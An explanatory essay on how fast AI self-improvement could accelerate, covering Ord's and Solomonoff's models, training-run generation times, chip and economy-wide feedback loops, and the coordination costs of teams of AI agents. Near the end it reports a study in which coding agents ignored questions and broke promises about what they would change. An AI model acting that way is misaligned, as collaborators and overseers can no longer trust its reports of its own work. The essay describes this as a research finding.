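If each round of an improvement loop takes three months and squares a score, a score of 2 grows to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within a year. The score doubles once in the first round and eight times in the fourth, so its doubling time falls from three months to about 11 days, and it keeps halving with every round. But the growth has no asymptote, meaning no date at which the score becomes infinite, because every round still takes three months. Ord considers this kind of growth, faster than exponential but without an asymptote, the default for a loop that accelerates.

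Rising growth rates are therefore not a sign of an approaching asymptote. An index that grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, then 30 percent and so on would rise about 310-fold in a year but never reach an asymptote. Ord adds that no finite amount of data can show whether an asymptote is coming, since that depends on all the later rounds. He suggests also looking at how quickly and how far a developer can cut its generation time.

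METR's time horizon would go to infinity if a model stopped failing at the kinds of task in METR's test, but Ord points out that even then the model might lack abilities that the test does not measure, such as creativity.

### Solomonoff's example

Ord illustrates the role of generation time with a simplified model from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Suppose AI researchers do all the work of making computers faster, and run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take

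2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described a more gradual process, in which society buys artificial researchers who work alongside the human ones. The cost of computing halves every four years at first, and every two years once the artificial researchers match the human ones. His equations reach infinity after 4.6 years if a year's budget, at starting prices, buys as much research capacity as the whole human field has, and after 11 years if it buys a tenth as much. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, because computing had kept getting cheaper only through radically new technologies such as the transistor. He still thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely within the 11 years.

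Both versions let computers improve arbitrarily quickly. If no doubling could take less than three months, the first four doublings in Ord's version would still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, making computers 16 times as fast after three years and nine months. After that, their speed would double every three months, or grow 16-fold a year. A thousandfold gain would take five and a quarter years instead of just under four, and a millionfold gain would take seven and three quarters.

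A minimum time per round removes the asymptote, but growth still reaches 16-fold a year, up from about 1.4-fold at the start. That figure assumes each three-month round brings a twofold gain. If each round brought a fourfold gain, growth would be 256-fold a year.

Ord finds a similar course plausible for AI. Progress would start out exponential at a human pace and accelerate as automation shortened the rounds. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would become exponential again at a much higher rate, then level off as the technology neared its limits. He warns that AI research could become dangerously fast even if progress stayed exponential throughout. Research at ten times the human pace would make a decade's worth of progress each year.

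### The loops in AI development

AI systems can improve through several loops of very different lengths.

| Loop | Time for one round | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the software around a model | Seconds or more | The model stays the same |
| Fine-tuning a finished model | Half an hour for a small model, longer for a large one | The model's existing abilities |
| Full training run | About three months | Chips, and how far training can run in parallel |
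| New chip design | A year or more | Design, testing and manufacture |
| New chip factory | Several years | Construction and specialised equipment |
| New method of printing chips | Decades | Basic research and engineering |

The times for chip designs and factories are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The longest loop, an example from Ord, is finding a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly. An agent could rewrite the software around itself every few seconds, but it would soon have little left to gain unless someone also improved the model.

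A software intelligence explosion would probably have to include full training runs. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson of Forethought, estimates how much these runs would slow it down. At the time, a run took about three months, and a company's frontier models came one to two years apart. If a round consists of nine months of research followed by three months of training, even instant research would only shorten the round to three months.

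But a company can also shorten the training. If its methods become twice as efficient, it can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. Davidson roughly estimates that software efficiency has to double five times before progress becomes twice as fast. A sixth doubling would be enough to halve the training time, so shortening the training would make the acceleration take only about 20 percent longer. This assumes that companies can spread training over enough chips at once.

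The delay is larger if full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. Davidson modelled this case assuming software initially doubles about once a month.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months to infinity without retraining | With a 30-day first run | With a 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

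The model sets no minimum time for retraining, so by Ord's theorem the infinite endpoints should not be taken literally. The comparison between columns is more useful. If companies automate research piece by piece, they have time to shorten their training runs along the way, so retraining causes less delay. In this respect, gradual automation could lead to a faster explosion once it is complete.

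Companies have not generally been shortening their runs. Epoch AI found that training runs for notable models have lengthened by about 1.2 times a year since 2010. A faster takeoff would give companies a reason to reverse this, because a company that starts later can use better chips and a bigger budget. Suppose the computing power available for a run grows at a continuous rate g per year but is fixed once the run starts. A run of length L that ends on a given date then uses total computing power proportional to

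L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g.

Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* puts g at about 1.31, which makes the best length for a training run about nine months. If g were three times as high, it would be about three months.

Companies might also skip some full training runs. Eth and Davidson suggest relying more on fine-tuning and better software around the model, or finding ways to modify parts of an existing model. They note that fine-tuning was still much shorter than the main phase of training, but seemed to be getting longer as companies used it to develop new abilities.

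### How often new models come out

Major releases have become frequent. In data from Epoch AI, OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in six steps, which took 28 to 98 days each and averaged 56. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, also in six steps, which averaged 71 days.

Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, found that flagship releases from seven developers combined came an average of 38 days apart in 2023 and 8 days apart in the first half of 2026. A typical developer therefore went from one release about every nine months to one about every eight weeks. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said in November 2026 that AI's help in building its successors had contributed to the company's faster launch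 schedule.

These intervals don't measure generation times. Three teams that each need six months to build a model can together release one every two months. Several releases may also share one long training run and differ only in fine-tuning. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement, and the company may already be using the model in its own research by then. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times directly, especially for the main phase of training and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

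### Many overlapping loops

Ord's theorem describes a single loop. It does not cover Drexler's model of automated research, in which many loops run at once in different organisations, but it does suggest how such a system might behave.

Suppose twelve companies each take a year to build a model twice as good as their last, and they release their models a month apart. If they all follow the same curve, the best available model improves by about 6 percent a month. With only one company, it would double in performance once a year. Staggering the releases makes the steps smaller but leaves annual growth the same, because a project that starts in February can use a discovery another company published in January but will still take a year.

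The slowest loop that progress depends on can also set the long-run pace. Suppose software efficiency doubles every three months but can improve only fourfold on a given type of chip, and a new chip that allows another fourfold gain arrives every two years. Software reaches each chip's limit in six months, then stops improving for eighteen months until the next chip arrives. Its efficiency only doubles each year on average, though it could grow 16-fold a year if chips didn't limit it.

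Overlapping loops would not smooth progress if one loop dominated the rest, because the whole field would then jump whenever that loop did. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, set new records on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The records came about 53 days apart, and none was more than about 2.2 points from a straight line rising 14 points a year. Overlapping loops could produce progress this smooth, but most of the smoothness seems to have come from OpenAI's own frequent releases, which set ten of the thirteen records. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did smooth one jump, splitting a 4.8-point gap between two OpenAI records into steps of 2.8 and 2.0.

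Smoothing also fails when the loops move together. Companies waiting for the same new chip will tend to jump at the same time when it arrives, and a discovery that spreads quickly can speed up the whole field. Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year for leading models without reasoning, less than half the rate for reasoning models.

The claim about the slowest loop would be wrong if progress could continue without it. In the example, software stops improving until the next chip arrives because the old chip allows only a fourfold gain. If it allowed a millionfold gain, software could keep doubling every three months for about five years before needing a new chip.

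## Improving software alone compared with improving chips, energy and the wider economy

When software nears the limit of what existing chips allow, AI can still speed up its own development by helping to design better chips or build more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves everything about AI except the computing power, including training methods and data. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work of making more chips, from mining raw materials to running the factories.

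Davidson and colleagues compare the loops using effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Doubling the number of chips and tripling software efficiency gives six times the effective compute.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it would accelerate by itself | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about three months | About 50% | 10¹² |
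| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into factories and making a new stock of chips: many months | About 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Building factories: years | About 80% | 10⁵ |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but the first few chips make little difference. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about once a year, which suggests that it takes about a year to make as many chips as already exist. A developer could benefit sooner by reserving the new chips for its largest training runs.

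Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record how their own staff do it. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other companies, the tasks are more varied, and experiments happen in the physical world. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots.

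### Narrow and wide explosions

A software intelligence explosion needs only the first of these three loops, software. An "AI-technology" explosion needs both software and chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion needs chip production as well.

Davidson and colleagues expect a full-stack explosion to be the least sudden kind, even though an extra loop can only speed progress up. It happens only when the two quicker loops are too weak to cause an explosion on their own, so it can't start until factories are built.

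Progress is most likely to accelerate if all three loops operate together. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of this at about 90 percent, compared with 75 percent for software and chip technology combined. Historically, each doubling of spending on hardware research has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Some of that spending went on equipment, which AI researchers would not supply, so the return on research labor alone must be lower. Davidson and colleagues still expect each doubling of that labor to produce more than one doubling of computing power per dollar.

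The argument for acceleration is simpler for chip production. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so output grows in proportion to input even if nobody improves the design. Any improvement then makes growth accelerate. Scarce raw materials could counteract this, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

Energy largely determines how far the hardware loops can go. Chips of the current kind might become a hundred times better, or a million times if they approached Landauer's limit, the least energy that an irreversible computation can use. The estimate for chip production assumes only energy captured on Earth. Capturing all the Sun's output from space would allow a further billionfold increase. Even without that, the three loops together allow a 10²³-fold gain, compared with 10¹² for software alone.

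These limits also affect speed, because an accelerating loop gets faster the longer it runs. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Davidson and colleagues think it conceivable that it could eventually double every day or so, about a hundred times as fast. As evidence that physical production could keep up, they point out that a fruit fly population, including its brains, can double in days. But a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary programs, and flies reproduce without the specialised equipment that chipmaking needs, such as ASML's lithography machines. The comparison shows that matter can organise itself into something that computes within days, but it is weak evidence that a chip industry could grow that fast.

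The feedback loops could combine in at least three ways. If the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate progress, it might begin at roughly its 2020–2024 pace and speed up over years as robots build factories. A software explosion might bring a thousandfold gain within months, then slow down, followed by a long wait for better hardware. Or software might improve a millionfold or more and help shorten the hardware delays before reaching its limits. Davidson and colleagues find all three fairly plausible. In the first two, AI far beyond human ability would arrive only after a long industrial expansion, and they think this possibility has received too little attention.

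### Adding chips to the growth equation

The equation for a software-only loop kept the stock of chips, C, fixed. Suppose instead that better software leads to more chips, because AI helps design and build them or because better AI earns the money to buy them. Then

C = c × A^γ,

where A is software efficiency, c is a constant and γ measures how strongly the chip supply responds. Research labour is still C × A, so it now rises as A^(1+γ), and the percentage growth rate of A becomes proportional to

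A^(λ(1+γ)−β).

The loop accelerates when λ(1+γ) is greater than β. In the earlier slowing case, λ was 0.6 and β was 0.7, and each doubling took about 7 percent more time than the last. With γ at 0.25, λ(1+γ) is 0.75, and each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the last. A γ of 0.25 is a fairly weak response, in which a doubling of software efficiency leads to 19 percent more chips. With these values of λ and β, any increase in chips above 12 percent per doubling is enough for the loop to accelerate.

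If the first doubling of software takes six months, software improves about 220-fold in five years with a fixed chip stock, and about 4,100-fold if the chip stock grows in response. The chip stock grows only eightfold in that time.

If the number of chips grows at a steady percentage rate for reasons unrelated to AI progress, software growth eventually settles at a steady rate too. With the values above, software would then double six times for every doubling of chips. Progress could be very fast, but it would stop accelerating because better software would not speed up the growth in chips.

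The formula also assumes that new chips appear the moment software improves, but building them takes years. Suppose chips arrive two years after the software gains that paid for them. If software doubles every six months, it doubles four times during the wait, and with γ at 0.25 the company has half as many chips as the formula predicts. If software doubles every month, it doubles 24 times, and the company has one sixty-fourth as many. The faster software improves, the more the chip supply behaves as if it were fixed. Chip production therefore limits any feedback loop that needs extra chips to accelerate, unless AI also shortens the time it takes to build chips.

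### Broad automation as the main driver

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues for a much wider loop, in which AI does ordinary work throughout the economy and the extra output pays for more computing power. Its first argument is historical. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022, and private and public research and development accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is far more to gain from automating all labour than from automating research alone.

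The second argument is that research jobs are hard to automate completely. Epoch AI went through 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six can be done by abstract reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. By the time AI could do the whole job, it could probably do most other jobs too, so people would see waves of automation in ordinary work before research sped up sharply.

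Epoch AI's third argument is that software research needs experiments as well as ideas. One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If labour and experiment compute were as hard to substitute for each other in AI research, a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold. Further progress would then require more chips, which means automating much of the semiconductor industry and its suppliers.

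*GATE* (2025), also from Epoch AI, is an economic model of this wide loop. Investment pays for chips and research, which together raise effective compute. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and more copies can work on each task. This raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Hardware and software each follow a version of Jones's equation that uses research spending in place of the number of researchers.

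In *GATE*, better software improves every chip a company owns, while better chip designs improve only the chips it buys from then on. A company with 100,000 chips and the money for another 25,000 ends up with 125,000 if nothing improves. If its software becomes twice as efficient, those chips do the work of 250,000. If new chips instead become twice as good for the same price, the company has the equivalent of only 150,000.

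*GATE* also makes chips more expensive when the world tries to add them quickly. One buyer can get two Nvidia H100s, which are chips for training AI, for about $30,000 each. But if everyone wants ten times as many at once, suppliers run short of factories and equipment, and each chip costs more. This captures some of the friction missing from the formula with γ. Other simplifications may make the modelled loop too smooth or too quick. *GATE* treats training as continuous, so it has no generation time. It also assumes a planner who invests in whatever is best for consumers over the long run, and it leaves out data as a separate input.

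The main reply to the case for broad automation is that software can improve first because it doesn't require building anything physical. A company that finds a better training method can use it on the chips it already has. A company that designs a better robot still needs a factory to make it, and its customers have to rearrange their work around the machine.

Epoch AI's first two arguments are weak against this reply. The share of past growth due to research measures how valuable research has been to the economy, not how quickly one small field can improve. AI software could become a thousand times more efficient in a year while adding little to national output that year. Medical scientists are also a poor guide to AI researchers, because they do physical tasks such as preparing tissue samples, while AI researchers work mostly on computers. AI companies can also collect all the data they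 need about that work.

The argument about experiments is much stronger. Epoch AI concludes from it that a software-only explosion is unlikely, while Davidson and colleagues think software progress is about as likely as not to accelerate. They disagree mainly about whether extra ideas can make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict, so they don't settle the question.

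A company can also pursue both loops at once. It can sell AI for ordinary work and use the proceeds to expand its research, so broad automation can pay for the chips that the software loop uses. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

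### Where recent gains have come from

In 2025, Epoch AI expected bigger computing infrastructure to drive AI progress more than research ideas would. By contrast, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

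机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, includes some of the data. Three Claude models from June 2024 to February 2025 were equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. Yet their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 130 to 140.5. The later stages, in which models learn from feedback on tasks, must have produced most of that gain. The example shows that a model can improve a lot without a better first stage, but the later stages also use computing power.

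IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects that progress may keep speeding up as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs do not get much bigger.

By one outside estimate, algorithms play a large but less dominant role. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability. They then used three families of Meta's LLaMA models to measure how much ability extra compute adds by itself, since the models within each family differed in size but shared the same training methods. They attributed any improvement that compute could not explain to algorithms. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about sixfold a year.

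The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, a little over half. This figure is very uncertain because estimates of yearly efficiency gains from the three LLaMA families are about 5, 4 and 20 times, and the full range runs from 1 to 50 times. Algorithms could account for anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths of the improvement.

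Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. The two gains multiply, so together they would have cut the cost of matching AlexNet nearly 500-fold.

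None of this shows that software would keep improving at the same rate on a fixed stock of chips. A small final training run may depend on thousands of experiments that came before it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Quadrupling research compute then makes progress about 1.9 times as fast, even with no additional human or AI researchers. Anthropic's total spending on compute has roughly quadrupled each year. If its research compute has kept pace, much of the progress that seems to come from better ideas has depended on having more chips to test them.

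Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run count against a software-only loop, but guesses that the effect is small. Companies probably measure their algorithmic gains every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. Davidson asks companies to publish the figures needed to test this.

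The software loop has also depended on the outside world for data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, so the proportions may differ for leading models. People wrote much of the text behind these gains, so a closed software loop would have to produce its own material or learn from how customers use its products.

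Spending and efficiency together give a crude estimate of γ, the response of chips to software. If software improves sixfold a year and this causes all of compute's fourfold annual growth, γ is about 0.77. The true figure must be lower, because investors also spend on expectations and one company can buy chips that others would have used. But with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.7, a little over a fifth of 0.77 would be enough for acceleration. The wide loop is probably limited more by the delay in building than by the size of the response.

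AI has also improved hardware directly. Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, had found a way to schedule computing jobs that recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up one calculation used in training the Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent, and simplified a circuit in a forthcoming chip. Savings of about 1 percent are worth a lot of money to Google but are far smaller than a sixfold yearly gain in software efficiency.

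### The loop in Drexler's model

Drexler's hypothesis covers every human task, so the loop it implies eventually includes chip design, mining, construction and power generation as well as research on algorithms. His claim that people need not slow the loop down is narrower, since it concerns basic research, most of which belongs to the software loop. His model therefore contains a fast software loop inside slower, wider ones.

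AlphaEvolve fits this account quite well. A single tool improved a data centre, a training program and a chip, and each gain slightly lowers the cost of building the next tool. It also suggests that the loops may overlap more than Davidson and colleagues' order implies, because a chip company that can buy a general model does not have to wait for AI companies to finish automating their own research.

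Drexler's process can therefore keep accelerating even if software improvement alone cannot, but only as fast as people and robots can build. A strong software feedback loop would make the early stage much faster, and could use up most of the room for improving software before the first new factory opened.

The wide loop also needs many more participants. Davidson and colleagues expect whoever owns the most chips and the best algorithms to control a software explosion, most likely in the United States and possibly within one company. Improving chips would require cooperation from firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would also favour countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. These countries and firms could bargain for a share of the gains because the loop would need what they make, but they would not necessarily get access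 to the most capable AI.

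## What it costs to coordinate many specialised research systems

Specialised research systems have to spend some of their effort coordinating, and a single integrated system would avoid part of this. Coordination can slow a takeoff by lengthening each round of the improvement loop, or by lowering λ, the exponent that determines how much extra researchers add.

Coordination lowers λ only if each researcher loses more productivity to it as the group grows. Suppose every AI researcher spends a third of its time on messages and reports, however many colleagues it has. With λ at 0.6, research is about 22 percent slower throughout, but this doesn't change whether it accelerates or slows down. Suppose instead that each researcher becomes 15 percent less productive whenever the number of researchers doubles. Useful labour then rises only 1.7-fold per doubling, which has the same effect as lowering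 λ to 0.46. In the earlier accelerating case, where β was 0.5, progress would now slow down, as it would with any loss above about 11 percent per doubling.

### Six costs of dividing the work

One researcher could do all of the project described earlier, which trains a model on the same text in a different order. If separate systems choose the experiment, write the code, run the training and analyse the results, the project has at least six extra kinds of overhead.

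| Cost | Example | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the task | Telling the coding system that the amount of text must stay the same | Adds time at each hand-off |
| Passing on context | Explaining which runs crashed and why | Uses labour, and lowers λ if each system must follow more work as the group grows |
| Waiting | Analysis cannot start until training ends | Adds time |
| Duplicated work | Two systems test the same order | Lowers λ |
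| Errors that build up | A mislabelled file spoils every later step | Adds time for repeats |
| Checking results | Rerunning a surprising experiment | Adds time, and lowers λ if a few checkers serve a growing group |

Poor specification is a common cause of failure. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Ion Stoica and colleagues, sorted failures in more than 1,600 records of AI teams at work into 14 types, which fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. The models were older ones such as GPT-4, so the types of failure probably apply better to today's systems than their frequency does.

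Passing on context can lose information, as Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems*, explain with a standard result from information theory. Let C be everything one agent has read and worked out, M the message it writes for the next agent, and Y the right answer. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The agent writes the message using only C, so the message can't reveal more about the answer than C does.

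Splitting information among agents can lead to much worse decisions. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and these favoured the better option when combined. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents were right about 85 percent of the time, and groups of other models were right 17 to 36 percent of the time.

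However, the inequality favours a single agent only if it makes good use of everything it has read. Language models can miss important details in long or cluttered material, and Tran and Kiela accept that a well-organised team may then do better. An AI company's research also produces far more material than one model can read at once, so an integrated system would have to summarise it too, and would lose some information.

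How long agents wait for one another depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes FormaTheoria, a project in which AI converts mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. One of its proofs contains 30,298 statements, and the longest chain of statements that depend on one another has 458 levels. If every statement took equally long, even unlimited agents could finish only about 66 times as fast as one. In practice, working in parallel made the project 4.2 times as fast, partly because the system makes changes one at a time when they could affect the whole proof. Faster copies of an AI researcher can get past this limit because they shorten every step in the chain, which adding more copies doesn't do.

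Duplicated work may be a bigger problem for AI than for people, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on one software project, 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name. In another test, agents were free to build anything impressive, and more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other. Human researchers differ in training and taste, so a λ estimated from people could be too high for copies of a single model. Giving the copies different instructions or information should reduce the problem.

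### A ten-step pipeline

Suppose a project has ten steps of one day each, and each hand-off goes right 98 percent of the time. If any error spoils the result, the project succeeds with probability

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If a final test exposes every failure and the team then starts again, a correct result takes 12.2 days on average.

Now suppose the team checks the work after every step, catches nine errors in ten, and repeats only the faulty step.

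| | One pass through the project | Chance of success | Average time to a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 10 days | 82% | 12.2 days |
| Each check takes 0.1 days | 11.2 days | 98% | 11.4 days |
| Each check takes 0.25 days | 12.7 days | 98% | 13.0 days |

The quick checks add 1.2 days to each pass but save 0.8 days overall, because the team rarely has to start again. The slow checks take more time than they save. The time spent equals the time saved when a check takes about 0.18 days. Checking saves more time in a longer pipeline. With fifty steps, the quick checks cut the average time to a correct result from 137 days to 62.

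These figures hold only if the final test uses no resources and is never wrong. Much research has no such test. In that case, without checks, 18 percent of the results would be wrong, and later rounds would build on them because nobody would know which ones they were. The checks may also be less effective than they appear, since a checker that is a copy of the model that made a mistake may not detect it.

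An integrated system would avoid hand-off errors but could still make mistakes within each step. A separate checker that doesn't share the first system's assumptions might catch some of those mistakes, which is an advantage of dividing the work.

### Drexler's case for specialisation

Drexler argues that different services need different abilities, and that a general agent and a set of services would organise similar functions differently. On this view, a single system that did all of AI research would still have to divide the work internally, but in ways that are harder for people to see. Human organisations can do what no individual can because their members know different things. Separate services can also compete and check one another, and Drexler thinks they can do all this without sacrificing efficiency.

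The claim about efficiency is the weakest part. Even if a single system divides its work internally, passing results between its parts can take much less effort than passing them between separate systems, because it doesn't have to write them out for a reader who lacks the background. In his 2023 review, Drexler conceded that language models had weakened his argument about complexity significantly, though not decisively, by showing how one system could have a broad range of abilities.

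Rohin Shah's point about end-to-end training suggests another advantage of integration. If developers train a whole system on its final results, training can improve how its parts exchange information, whereas separately built services must use the interfaces their designers chose. Richard Ngo similarly expects unified agents to have a more efficient internal structure. Neither argument shows how large the advantage would be in AI research, where each final result may take months, leaving little to train on.

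The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition favours turning tools into agents, because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and calculations learns more efficiently than one that waits for instructions. This is a good argument against passive tools but a weaker one against specialisation, since a service that only improves training methods can still choose its own experiments, as the agents in Chen and colleagues' study did.

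In the post *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Wei Dai argues that AI could make very large organisations more efficient. Companies stop growing partly because coordination gets harder as they add people, largely because employees want different things. If every worker were an AI system loyal to the same chief executive, most of that difficulty would disappear. If Dai is right, there could still be many specialised systems, but one company would probably own them, whereas Drexler's model also allows for a market of separate suppliers.

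Some experimental evidence supports Dai's view that conflicting aims reduce what a group achieves. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64 percent of the best possible value, compared with 30 percent when each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. Larger teams were also more passive. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

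Better management removed much of this loss. With a lead agent instructed to put the most valuable jobs first, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent, but teams of sixteen did not. In another test with Opus 5, teams scheduling urgent medical appointments succeeded 70.5 percent of the time, compared with 84.3 percent for a single coordinator. Clearer instructions raised the teams' success rate to 95.3 percent. Much of the gap therefore came from poorly specified tasks and unclear responsibility, which an organisation can fix without merging its agents.

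Even so, shared aims don't solve every coordination problem. In Anthropic's hiring experiment, the agents all had the goal of finding the right answer, but most groups failed to combine their members' information.

### Which tasks gain from several agents

The most systematic comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested a single agent against four kinds of team: agents that worked independently, agents that debated one another, agents under a coordinator, and a mixture of the last two. All had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The study covered 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark.

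| Task | Success rate of one agent | Success rate of teams relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 57% to 81% higher |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% lower to 9% higher |
| Office tasks | 63% | 11% lower to 6% higher |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 19% lower to 2% higher |
| Fixing software problems | 52% | 2% to 15% lower |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 39% to 70% lower |

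The average difference between teams and single agents was close to zero, but the tasks varied widely. In financial analysis, one agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third studies its operations. In Minecraft, each action determines what is possible next. A single agent looked up a recipe, put the materials in place and made the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

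Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, because there was less left to gain and coordination still used part of the budget. Teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, to match a single agent's performance. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grew 17-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold under a coordinator. However, these estimates come from token use, and the teams' actual failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of a single agent.

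AI research contains both kinds of task. Testing a hundred training settings resembles financial analysis, because the tests can run independently. Tracing why a large training run has started to fail is more like Minecraft, because each test depends on the result of the last one. Splitting up the work should save time on tasks of the first kind but could waste time on those of the second.

Comparing systems on equal computing budgets is a fair way to measure efficiency but a less useful way to measure speed. A company racing a competitor might pay for six times as many tokens to get a result in half the time. The teams also had at most four agents, so the study provides little evidence about how overhead grows in large groups. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested larger teams that built web applications. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight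 agents and then rose. Beyond eight, total use must have grown faster than the number of agents, and this kind of overhead lowers λ.

Tran and Kiela also found an advantage for single agents. They tested single agents and teams on questions that require linking several facts, and gave every arrangement the same number of tokens for thinking. With 500 tokens, a single agent answered 39 percent correctly on average, compared with 34 to 38 percent for four of the team arrangements. Teams did better than the single agent when given only 100 tokens, but neither could do much useful reasoning with so few.

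Splitting programming work between agents can lower the success rate when their tasks overlap. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) created 652 tasks that each required adding two features to the same code. When two agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 took one feature each, they succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both. Messages between the agents reduced conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate. Agents ignored questions, sent information too late and broke promises about what they would change. Khatua and colleagues chose features that were likely to interfere with each other, so agents should do better on ordinary projects with cleaner divisions.

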